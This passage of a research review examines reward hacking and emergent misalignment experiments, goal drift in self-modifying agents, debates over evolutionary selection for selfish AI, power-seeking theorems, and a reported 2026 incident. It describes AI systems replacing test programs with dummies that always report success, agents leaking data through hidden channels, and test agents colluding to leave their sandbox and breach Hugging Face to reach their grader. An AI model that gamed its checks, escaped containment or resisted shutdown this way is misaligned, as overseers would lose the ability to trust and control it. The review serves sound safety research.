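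Preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting each reduced the effect. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. Anthropic reported that it cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the models still hacked almost all the time.

Inoculation changed a few words in the prompt and kept the tasks, hacks and rewards the same, yet the model learned something different from them. Knowing which actions earn reward is therefore not enough to predict how a model will generalise. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggest that a model may go from learning that it does bad things to learning that it is a bad model. If the prompt says that hacking is fine, the model has no bad act to generalise from.

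Outsiders can't repeat the original experiment because Anthropic has not released the model or the training tasks. Three groups have published related experiments on open models in 2026, with very different results.

| Experiment | Models | How the models knew about the hacks | Wider misbehaviour | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic's own | prompts or documents | strong | large reduction |
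| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | prompts or documents | inconsistent | unclear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | found them in training | almost none | tried only the reverse |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | prompts, with or without documents | clear | prevented it |

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained models on programming-contest problems with three possible hacks. Most models learned to hack, but the effects on their other behaviour were uneven. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI trading program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. One version of Olmo 7B invented one in 65 per cent of trials but misbehaved in only 2.5 to 5.5 per cent of cases on three other tests. This looks more like a tendency triggered by certain situations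 than a standing goal. The comparison model, trained without working hacks, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so hacking may not account for all of the increase.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov let models discover a much wider range of hacks for themselves. GPT-OSS 120b replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" before such hacks. Hacking carried over to some new tasks, but the two models showed essentially no new misbehaviour in other settings. The researchers tried to induce such misbehaviour by telling the models during training that hacking was terrible and forbidden, thinking that hacking anyway might teach the models to defy good instructions. The models kept hacking, but their scores on the misbehaviour tests barely changed.

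These models did not seem to have a general drive for reward either. They often tried one exploit in an unfamiliar task and then gave up, although a slightly longer search would have revealed another. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them. They also note that the training may have been too short or poorly tuned to produce anything stronger.

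The clearest replication came in September from *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. With inoculation prompts, the models hacked just as much but scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that had never hacked.

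The researchers then tried replacing the prompts with earlier training on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe hacking favourably and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. How a model describes an action apparently does not reliably predict how it will generalise from being rewarded for it.

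It is still unclear why the results differ so much. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to treat it as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny found wider misbehaviour in models that had only read hints in a prompt. The type of model may matter, but both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models developed broad misbehaviour when the researchers trained them directly on bad examples.

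There are also doubts about inoculation prompting. A model trained with an unusual prompt may learn to behave badly only when that prompt is present, in which case removing the prompt would improve the test results whatever it said. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* investigates this possibility in seven earlier set-ups. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour behind triggers in the context. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* finds that complex traits may need detailed prompts, which is a problem for developers who don't know in advance what they want to prevent.

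### Goals in systems that change themselves

Each of these experiments follows a single training run under human control. If a system repeatedly modifies itself, small changes in its goals could also build up. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this, called intent drift, in which successive updates move a system's priorities away from its intended goals. For example, a research agent might gradually come to prioritize publishable results over replicable ones.

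They describe six forms of risk: intent drift, accumulating mistakes, false information entering a system's memory, weakening safeguards, bias in the evaluator, and descendants inheriting unsafe tendencies. Their taxonomy lists five domains where such changes can arise or persist: an agent's stored memories and skills, the model's weights, evaluation and feedback, the underlying computing platform, and the procedures and interactions that shape further updates. Suppose a coding agent gets past a permission check while fixing a bug. The failure ends there if the agent keeps no record, but if it saves the workaround as a reusable skill and the evaluator checks only whether the bug is gone, later versions may use the workaround routinely.

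To measure drift, Gong and colleagues compare the risk r before and after each update:

Δr = r(Sₜ₊₁) − r(Sₜ)

Sₜ is the system after t updates. Both measurements must use the same evaluator and environment. If the share of tasks with unauthorised actions rises from 2 to 3 per cent, Δr is one percentage point.

Gong and colleagues review much evidence about individual changes, but say existing studies do not by themselves establish drift across updates.

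| Change | What experiments have shown | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | narrow training can alter behaviour on unrelated tasks | priorities keep shifting over many self-made updates |
| Memory | false memories of permission can lead agents to act without it | such errors build up as agents reuse their memories |
| Safeguards | even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken them | repeated self-improvement removes them |
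| Inheritance | a model can pass on a trait through generated data that never mentions it | unsafe goals survive through long lines of descendants |

The closest example to drift over repeated rounds comes from a group of agents with fixed weights. Through repeated feedback on their tasks, the agents developed hidden ways of communicating that leaked confidential information, despite explicit rules and monitoring. This shows that unsafe behaviour can develop gradually without any change to the models, but it does not show that the agents' goals changed.

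Small risks of losing a safeguard could add up quickly over many updates. If each update has a 1 per cent chance of destroying a safeguard and nothing restores it, the safeguard has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 updates (0.99¹⁰⁰). If an independent check catches and reverses nine losses out of ten, the chance is about 90 per cent. These rates are invented, and real updates would not be independent of each other, but the example shows why checking each update matters more as the number of updates grows.

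Turner's robot suggests a reason to expect less drift. A system that plans towards a goal should resist changes to that goal, because a successor with different aims would not pursue it. This resistance can prevent drift only if the system can foresee how an update will change its goals and can decide which updates to keep. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, benchmark scores largely determined which agents produced descendants, so an agent whose goals had drifted would have been just as likely to produce them as one whose goals had not, if it solved as many coding tasks.

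## Whether selection among AI systems favours self-interest

Selection continues after a training run ends. Companies release some models and cancel others, customers keep the agents that work for them, and developers build new versions from whatever succeeded last time. Nobody has to plan the overall result. Some researchers expect this wider process to favour AI systems that promote their own survival at people's expense, while others compare it to dog breeding, in which people select for the traits they want.

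### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin's three conditions from the first section are variation, inheritance and differences in spread. In his 1970 wording, offspring must inherit the differences in fitness, not just resemble their parents. AI systems can meet these conditions at several levels. The table covers model versions, fine-tuned copies (released models trained further for a particular use) and agent configurations (the instructions, tools and stored notes around a model).

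| | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | developers change the data, size or training | new versions reuse designs, data and sometimes weights | companies drop versions that sell badly |
| Fine-tuned copies | users train on different data | a copy starts with its parent's weights | people download some copies far more than others |
| Agent configurations | people, and sometimes agents, edit the files | files copy exactly | people share the set-ups that work |

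Selection affects how later models behave only to the extent that models succeed because of traits their successors inherit. Hendrycks mentions that Microsoft helped Internet Explorer by preventing users from removing it. An identical browser from another company would not have had this advantage. Similarly, a language model may spread because its owner also sells popular office software, in which case its success does little to shape how later models behave.

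The conditions are also undemanding. Cars and breakfast cereals meet them, so they can't by themselves tell us what AI systems will be like.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks adds two premises to Lewontin's conditions:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some agents will spread faster than others.
4. Competition will weaken people's control over which agents spread.
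5. Without that control, selfish agents will spread faster than agents that put people first.

He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, in his sense of the word, which requires no intention.

The first three premises are fairly safe. Armies, companies and private users want different things from an agent, which produces variety. The first premise would fail if one system got so far ahead that no population of rivals formed, but Hendrycks thinks gradual progress by many systems is more likely. The second premise can hold without literal copying, because developers who train a model from scratch still reuse earlier designs, data and training environments.

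For the fourth premise, Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year. The company stops checking each one, then asks for whole campaigns, and eventually gives the system a bank account and the power to hire people. Competitors have to do the same or fall behind. He also compares the chess program Deep Blue, which followed explicit rules that people could inspect, with today's neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they have given up control over which systems to copy, since they chose the networks deliberately.

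The fifth premise relies on a comparison between two equally useful agents. One is easy to switch off, while the other is so involved in a company's daily work that removing it would cause chaos. The company is more likely to keep the second, so being hard to remove helps an agent spread. In nature, organisms can also benefit from helping others, mainly when those others are relatives or will return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either reason for helping would protect people from far more capable AI systems. He accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

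### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Lewontin's conditions cover selection by farmers as well as by predators, but they argue that Hendrycks's prediction relies on what happens when nobody is choosing. Dog breeders have produced many gentle breeds by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from mating. This is natural selection by Lewontin's definition, yet it favours obedience.

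The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space helps describe how selection among AI systems differs from natural selection in biology. He places populations on several scales, rather than just asking whether they evolve by natural selection. These scales include how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether small changes tend to have small effects on fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features. AI systems are unusual on some of these scales. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so a model inherits features from many sources, and they can redesign a system in one large step. Most importantly, developers can predict some of the effects of a change and use those predictions to decide what to change.

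Borrowing between AI systems probably matters less than Boudry and Friederich suggest. Bacteria can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, yet the spread of resistance is still a standard example of natural selection. Foresight matters more, because a breeder can reject a harmful trait before it becomes common.

Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Current AI systems are domesticated. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by making altered copies of itself and competing with other models. An AI system would "go feral" if it began copying itself without human supervision, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that evolution among such systems could be very dangerous. They add that a highly intelligent system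 might plan its own successors. This would be neither domestication nor blind selection, and the result would depend on the system's goals.

The test shows who is selecting AI systems, but not which traits they select for. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated systems need not be safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Likewise, a company that prefers agents like the one in Hendrycks's example, which breaks the law without getting caught, is acting as a breeder and selecting for deception.

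Whether competition leads breeders to make bad choices is therefore an empirical question. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial and national competition. Airlines that neglect safety can lose customers and have to pay damages. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But plane crashes are obvious, and airlines pay for much of the damage. Competition is less likely to improve safety when harm appears late or falls on people who are not customers. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is also harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works.

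Boudry and Friederich also consider a selfish AI that hides its motives to pass selection. They find this argument close to circular, because the system must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide anything. But selection can produce deceptive behaviour without any motive to deceive, as in the Avida experiment described earlier, where programs evolved to stop copying themselves during a test. Boudry and Friederich make a stronger point when they ask why developers would fail to notice such a trait while it built up over many generations.

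### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry addressed this question in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). Their breeder scenario corresponds to domestication and their ecosystem scenario to going feral. According to the abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems. The parasites in Tierra fit this description. *Evolvable AI* also warns that current methods are moving AI towards open-ended evolution.

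Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer online version of his journal commentary, quotes several arguments against comparing AI development with domestication. One is that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which hardly affected how easily people could control them, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could make them harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is a poor guide to systems that can write software and operate computers.

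When anyone can download and modify a model, later users may select for popularity, the ability to get past filters, or skill at hacking, even if the original company selected for obedience. Müller and colleagues compare this to ecology. Boudry compares it to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred dogs and crops without a central plan, and argues that users' varied preferences make it less likely that one type of AI will take over.

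His comparison holds for traits on which users disagree, just as some people want a guard dog and others want a lapdog. But a trait that appeals to nearly every user can still spread everywhere. For example, an agent that seems to have finished its task will please almost anyone who can't check the work. And because there are many breeders, no single one can remove a harmful trait from the whole population.

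The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent described earlier. Müller and colleagues cite it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks that largely determined which agents had descendants, and that no agent reproduced outside the experiment. He is right that this is breeding. The agents produced their own variants but did not control which ones survived.

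In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues argue that the step from breeding to an ecosystem may be short, because a deceptive system could use its influence over people to gain the ability to copy itself. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the magazine version of Boudry's case, says we are further from this than they suggest. Both sides want to stop people from releasing self-replicating agents. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

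#### Failures that breeders don't see

The reply also argues that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in control. As AI systems become more complex, developers increasingly have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks. If developers test it on 10,000 tasks, they have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If customers then use it for 100 million tasks, it will fail disastrously about 100 times. Selection makes this worse if developers keep whichever system looks best in testing, because they can't select against a failure they never observe.

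In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that developers will often judge systems by outward behaviour, but points out that breeders always did so until modern genetics. This history shows that breeders can produce useful varieties without understanding the mechanism, but not that doing so is safe. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A bad potato variety takes time to grow and distribute, whereas a company can release a flawed model to millions of users in a day.

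### Whether anything stands to gain

Boudry's deeper objection is that current AI systems have no "locus of interest", meaning nothing that stands to gain from their behaviour. A moth doesn't understand what its deceptive markings do, but if they fool predators, the genes for them become more common, so the deception serves the genes. Boudry says a deployed language model has no comparable stake, because its spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. On his view, it writes deceptive text, as it writes love letters, because its training data contained both.

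He concludes that a "goal" in an evolved creature is a lasting drive tied to its own survival, while a "goal" in an AI system is a narrow target that depends on the situation. This resembles the earlier distinction between standing and assigned goals, but he also claims that real drives require natural selection.

The claim about spread is too strong. If a model hides a flaw during a safety test, its developer may release it and build the next version in the same way. If the test reveals the flaw, the developer will probably retrain the model. Successful deception can therefore affect which weights and training methods survive. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems trying to survive. But natural selection also preserves genes rather than whole moths, so this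 difference can't show that AI lacks a locus of interest.

There is no evidence that such a loop has run for long enough to build anything. Boudry notes that AI companies train against the deception they see, which puts deceptive models at a disadvantage. The loop would favour deception only where the deception regularly goes unnoticed.

AI systems can also do serious harm without self-interest. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an investigation which found that much of the agents' activity aimed at understanding or fooling the system that graded them. The paper adds that these observations don't establish how the agents acquired the behaviour. A narrow concern with a test score would be enough to explain much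 of what they did.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a fuller account of why only living things would have drives. An organism must constantly repair itself and find food, or it dies. Organisms have evolved internal substitutes for selection, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill. Language models don't have to maintain themselves, and they take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen concludes that they lack any drive for self-preservation or dominance.

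This is a good explanation of where animal drives came from, but it doesn't rule out other origins. The maze agents in the previous section acquired a persistent aim from ordinary training, although they had no body to maintain. Heylighen also argues that language models absorb human values from text. If so, they might also absorb the wish to survive, since people write about it.

### Flattery or dominance

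Boudry thinks the market currently pushes AI systems away from dominance. Companies, customers and regulators want them to be helpful and obedient, which can make them too cautious or sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear). Hendrycks also predicts sycophancy. People reward answers they believe are true, so a system that knows more than they do may earn more reward by confirming their mistakes.

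Boudry and Hendrycks disagree about what sycophancy leads to. Boudry sees it as a familiar product of commerce, like cigarettes that manufacturers design to be addictive. In this view, the intention is the seller's, and a desire for power in the AI system would have to come from somewhere else. Hendrycks expects systems that are good at seeming useful to gain more freedom and make themselves difficult to remove.

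Two events in 2025 support parts of both views. In April, OpenAI acted as a breeder should when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users too much. In August, the company removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but restored the old model for paying customers after many users who were attached to it complained. A system can therefore last longer because people like it, even if it has no drive to survive.

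This isn't selection for dominance. A chatbot that openly resisted its users would lose them, and OpenAI could still have refused to bring GPT-4o back. Hendrycks's argument applies better to agents that run a company's internal systems, because the company may keep an agent it dislikes if replacing it would take too much work.

### A model of when helpfulness persists

These arguments leave open how strongly people must favour helpful systems for helpfulness to survive competition. Lo and Zhao (2026) study this with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Their model extends a 2011 model by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo in which all members of a lineage face the same risks.

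Brennan, Lo and Zhao give a simple example. In 80 per cent of generations, the environment rewards copies of an agent that complete their task, and in the other 20 per cent it rewards copies that follow a rule of conduct. Copies that choose the wrong action leave no descendants. A single copy has the best chance of leaving descendants if it always completes the task. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule.

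Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth wins in the long run. If a share f of the copies complete the task, this average is 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f), plus a constant. It is highest when f is 0.8, the same matching rule as in the earlier comparison of Darwinian and Lamarckian adaptation. Each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but the lineage survives both kinds of generation. This explains how selection could preserve a behaviour that usually fails. In a test environment that rewards only task completion, however, any copy that follows the rule reduces the lineage's growth.

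In Lo and Zhao's model, a share f of a lineage's copies help people, at the cost of a fraction c of the resources they would otherwise use to replicate. In most generations, this slows the lineage down. With probability p, however, a shock such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown hits every copy at once. People then restore each helpful copy with probability s and each unhelpful copy with probability 1 − s. Ignoring rewards in normal times, the lineage's growth rate is

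G(f) = p · log[(1 − s)H + A + (2s − 1)Hf] + (1 − p) · log[m(1 − cf)]

H is the number of descendants that human restoration gives a copy after a shock, A is the number it has without human help, and m is the number an unhelpful copy has in a normal generation. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share of helpful copies that selection favours:

f* = p/c − (1 − p) · (1 − s + A/H) / (2s − 1)

The best share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. If s is one half, people restore both kinds equally and selection favours no helpfulness. The table gives results for a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent cost of helping.

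| Chance that people restore a helpful copy (s) | Recovery without people, relative to human restoration (A/H) | Helpful share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Helpfulness persists here because people help the lineages of helpful systems recover from setbacks. It disappears if unhelpful copies get the same help or if the lineage can recover without people. For helpfulness to last, AI systems must therefore depend on people, and people must be able to tell which systems help them.

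Rewards in normal times are much more powerful. If people give extra resources equal to a fraction B of an unhelpful copy's normal output, and choose recipients with the same accuracy s, selection favours complete helpfulness whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c, the fraction of output lost by helping. With 90 per cent accuracy and a 10 per cent loss, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. This is closer to how customers now pay for useful systems. The difficult case is help that nobody pays for, such as refusing a profitable request that would harm a third party.

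Lo and Zhao also show how helpfulness could decline once established. AI systems may get better at restoring themselves, or become so numerous that limited human support makes little difference to any one of them. People may also stop making the effort to reward helpful systems, because everyone shares the benefits regardless. Stricter control does not fully solve this. If evaluations are imperfect, very heavy penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply, and helpfulness that depended on restrictions can fade once people lift them. Even where selection preserves some helpfulness, that may not be enough to keep the human population from declining.

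The insurance result depends on copies acting independently, so that some help while others don't. If all copies of a lineage act alike, mixing has no advantage. With the numbers in the table, and if copies cannot recover without people, a completely helpful lineage would then beat a completely unhelpful one only if people restored helpful copies about 175 times as often as unhelpful ones. Copies with the same weights and similar instructions often do behave alike, so the table probably overstates how easily restoration alone would preserve helpfulness. Nobody has measured the model's parameters for real AI systems, so the model is mainly useful for showing which parameters matter.

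### Signs of a move from breeding to an ecosystem

Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until it is translated into measurable thresholds. They propose checking whether an AI system can create new instances by itself, whether changes persist in later instances, what produces variation, what determines which variants survive, and which outside computers and services the system can access. Under their proposal, developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of instructions, memories, tools and model changes, and would have to meet fixed limits before release, such as a ban on agents that obtain cloud computing for themselves.

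These checks show whether a system could evolve, but a system might pass most of them while people still decided which variants to keep. Researchers have reported that some current AI systems can copy themselves without human help in tests, but this is not yet evidence of selection.

Stronger evidence would be copies that keep running although no person or company has chosen to host them. This is harder for large models because they need expensive chips and electricity. Similarly, *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, notes that domestication can make them less able to thrive there, though some still do. An AI system might keep running without a willing host by using stolen computing power or earning money to pay for its own. A second sign would be changes that agents made themselves and that spread through later generations without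 anyone selecting them.

The clearest sign that selection favours self-interest would be variants becoming more common because people fail to remove them. Suppose operators delete 60 per cent of ordinary copies in each round but only 30 per cent of a variant that hides better, and the survivors then copy themselves at equal rates. The variant's numbers grow by a factor of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 per round relative to the others. If it starts at 1 per cent of the population, it will make up 73 per cent after ten rounds. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to antibiotic resistance, where incomplete treatment favours the bacteria that survive it.

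Boudry agrees that feral AI systems would probably be hard to eliminate, but he expects a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a global catastrophe. However, Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because the viruses have no source of variation. The history of computer viruses is therefore mainly evidence that defenders can keep up with human programmers, and little evidence that they could keep up with programs that redesign themselves.

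Lineage records would help identify such a contest early. A sudden increase in one kind of agent could simply mean that customers like it, so investigators would need to know who started each copy, what changed between generations, and whether the increase continued after people tried to stop it.

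## Whether goal-directed systems tend to seek power

Even without rivals, a system might seek power because power would help it reach its goal. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving oneself and acquiring resources.

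Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine does this without any hostility toward people. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador have argued that such fears attribute human drives to machines. One way to settle the matter is to ask what follows from having a goal at all, without assuming any drives.

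### A choice between shutdown and staying on

Suppose a robot has two buttons. One shuts it down permanently. The other opens a corridor with three rooms, and the robot will stay forever in whichever room it enters. Its goal assigns a reward to each of these four outcomes, but we don't know what the rewards are. If they are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a 3 in 4 chance that staying on is best. With 99 rooms, the chance would be 99 in 100. Staying on is more likely to be best because it allows more outcomes than shutdown does, even though the robot doesn't value its own existence.

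Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They counted rearrangements of rewards, so they didn't have to assume a particular distribution. For example, any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and a room gets it in the other 18.

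Here, an agent's power in a given state means how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the robot gets 0.5 on average once it has shut down. From the corridor it can pick the best of three rooms, which is worth 0.75 on average, so staying on gives it more power. This definition is so broad that taking care not to break a vase also counts as seeking power, because breaking it would remove options.

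The theorem about shutdown assumes a finite number of states and an agent that sees the whole state and acts optimally to maximize its average reward over an unlimited future. Shutdown must be a state that the agent can't leave, and there must be at least two other states where it could settle. The theorem describes where such an agent tends to end up, not how it gets there. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most goals.

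The count also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the robot could do any one of four chores before shutting down, and its reward could depend on which chore it did. Then four outcomes would include shutdown and three would not, so only three draws in seven would favour staying on.

So far, none of this concerns power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power from others.

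### Systems that are not optimal

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so the first theorem doesn't apply to them directly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions that has an adjustable setting, such as a list of how much each outcome is worth, is retargetable if every setting that leads to one group of outcomes can be rearranged to lead to another group instead. If there are always n such rearrangements, and they never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour the second group as the first.

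The paper's example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player either dies at once by running into a ghost or survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. If these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders, and each is a different setting for the player. A player that always chooses the most valuable outcome dies under two settings and survives under four. The same is true of a player that always chooses the least valuable outcome. Even a player that ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random counts as retargetable, since it survives two times in three. The theorem excludes a player that runs into the ghost whatever its setting. So "tends to seek power" describes how many settings lead to survival, and it doesn't imply that the player plans or wants anything.

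The same reasoning applies to training, with the reward function as the setting and the trained policy as the result. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable. A weak method might produce the same clumsy behaviour whatever the reward, while a strong one can produce whatever behaviour is rewarded. If they are right, the tendency to seek power comes with the ability to train for any task, which developers want. They call it speculation that such training will eventually produce systems that take power from people.

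### How much the theorems show

Developers don't draw goals at random, so counting goals doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. This is a weakness of both the theorems and the argument that counts how many goals fit the training data. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

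A better reply is that the original argument doesn't depend on goals being random. People want AI systems to run shops, manage power grids and test drugs, and nearly all such jobs go worse if the system loses its budget or somebody switches it off halfway. The goals developers choose may therefore give a system reason to stay on more often than random goals would.

Short-sighted goals weaken the incentive. Let γ be the value of a reward one step from now as a fraction of its value today, and give the corridor a reward of its own. Staying on is then worth (1 − γ)c + γm, where c is the corridor's reward and m is that of the best room. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that this beats shutdown is

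(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

At γ = 0 the robot compares only the corridor with shutdown, and the chance is 50 per cent. The chance rises to 62.5 per cent at γ = 0.5 and approaches 75 per cent as γ approaches 1.

A goal can also be limited to a single task. An agent that has to book a flight gains nothing from still running next week. But better access and more information are still useful to the agent during the task, and developers are training agents for longer and longer tasks.

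Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, keeps the assumption of random desires and asks how rationality would then bias an agent's choices. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards choices that leave more options later. The first applies, for example, when someone can choose an apple, a pear, or a coin toss between them, because taking the fruit they prefer is better than tossing the coin. The second matches part of Bostrom's list, and the third is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. But Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on the list, and he concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

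Another dispute is about how strong an AI system's desire for power would be. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. They compare such systems to states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states also hold back for fear of retaliation, which a far more capable AI system might not have to worry about.

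In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making success slightly more likely, a million dollars promotes almost any goal, including writing a good haiku. But it doesn't follow that a poet should get a million dollars before writing one.

Keeping one's goals is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that developers will plausibly build systems that judge the future by their present values, with preferences of the form

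E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]

Here V₀ is what the system values now and sₜ is the state of the world at time t. Such a system rates a future as worse if its values change in a way that leads it to act differently. According to this reply, a system resists changes to its goals because it has a particular kind of preference, which developers might or might not create.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case to compare with these arguments. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other. But many of them began working together on an improvised message board, got online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. About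 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

There had been earlier signs. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training left each other notes and reached the internet without permission. In late June, agents taking the same test gained control of an internal service. Agents also compromised some of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

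The fullest account of the agents' motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. The table shows the reasons for joining the attack that appeared in 100 agents' written reasoning around the time they joined. An agent can be counted under several reasons.

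| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored them, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The numbers are approximate because a language model sorted the reasons and the investigators did not check its work in detail. The pattern still looks a lot like instrumental convergence, since agents with many different tasks sought the same few things. Two-thirds of this group sought access that others could use too. METR adds that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were looking for something interesting.

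However, these agents had similar final goals. They ran mostly on the same model, took the same test and aimed to get a pass from what they believed was the same scorer. The incident shows that similar goals can lead agents to seek unauthorised access, but it is weak evidence about systems with very different goals.

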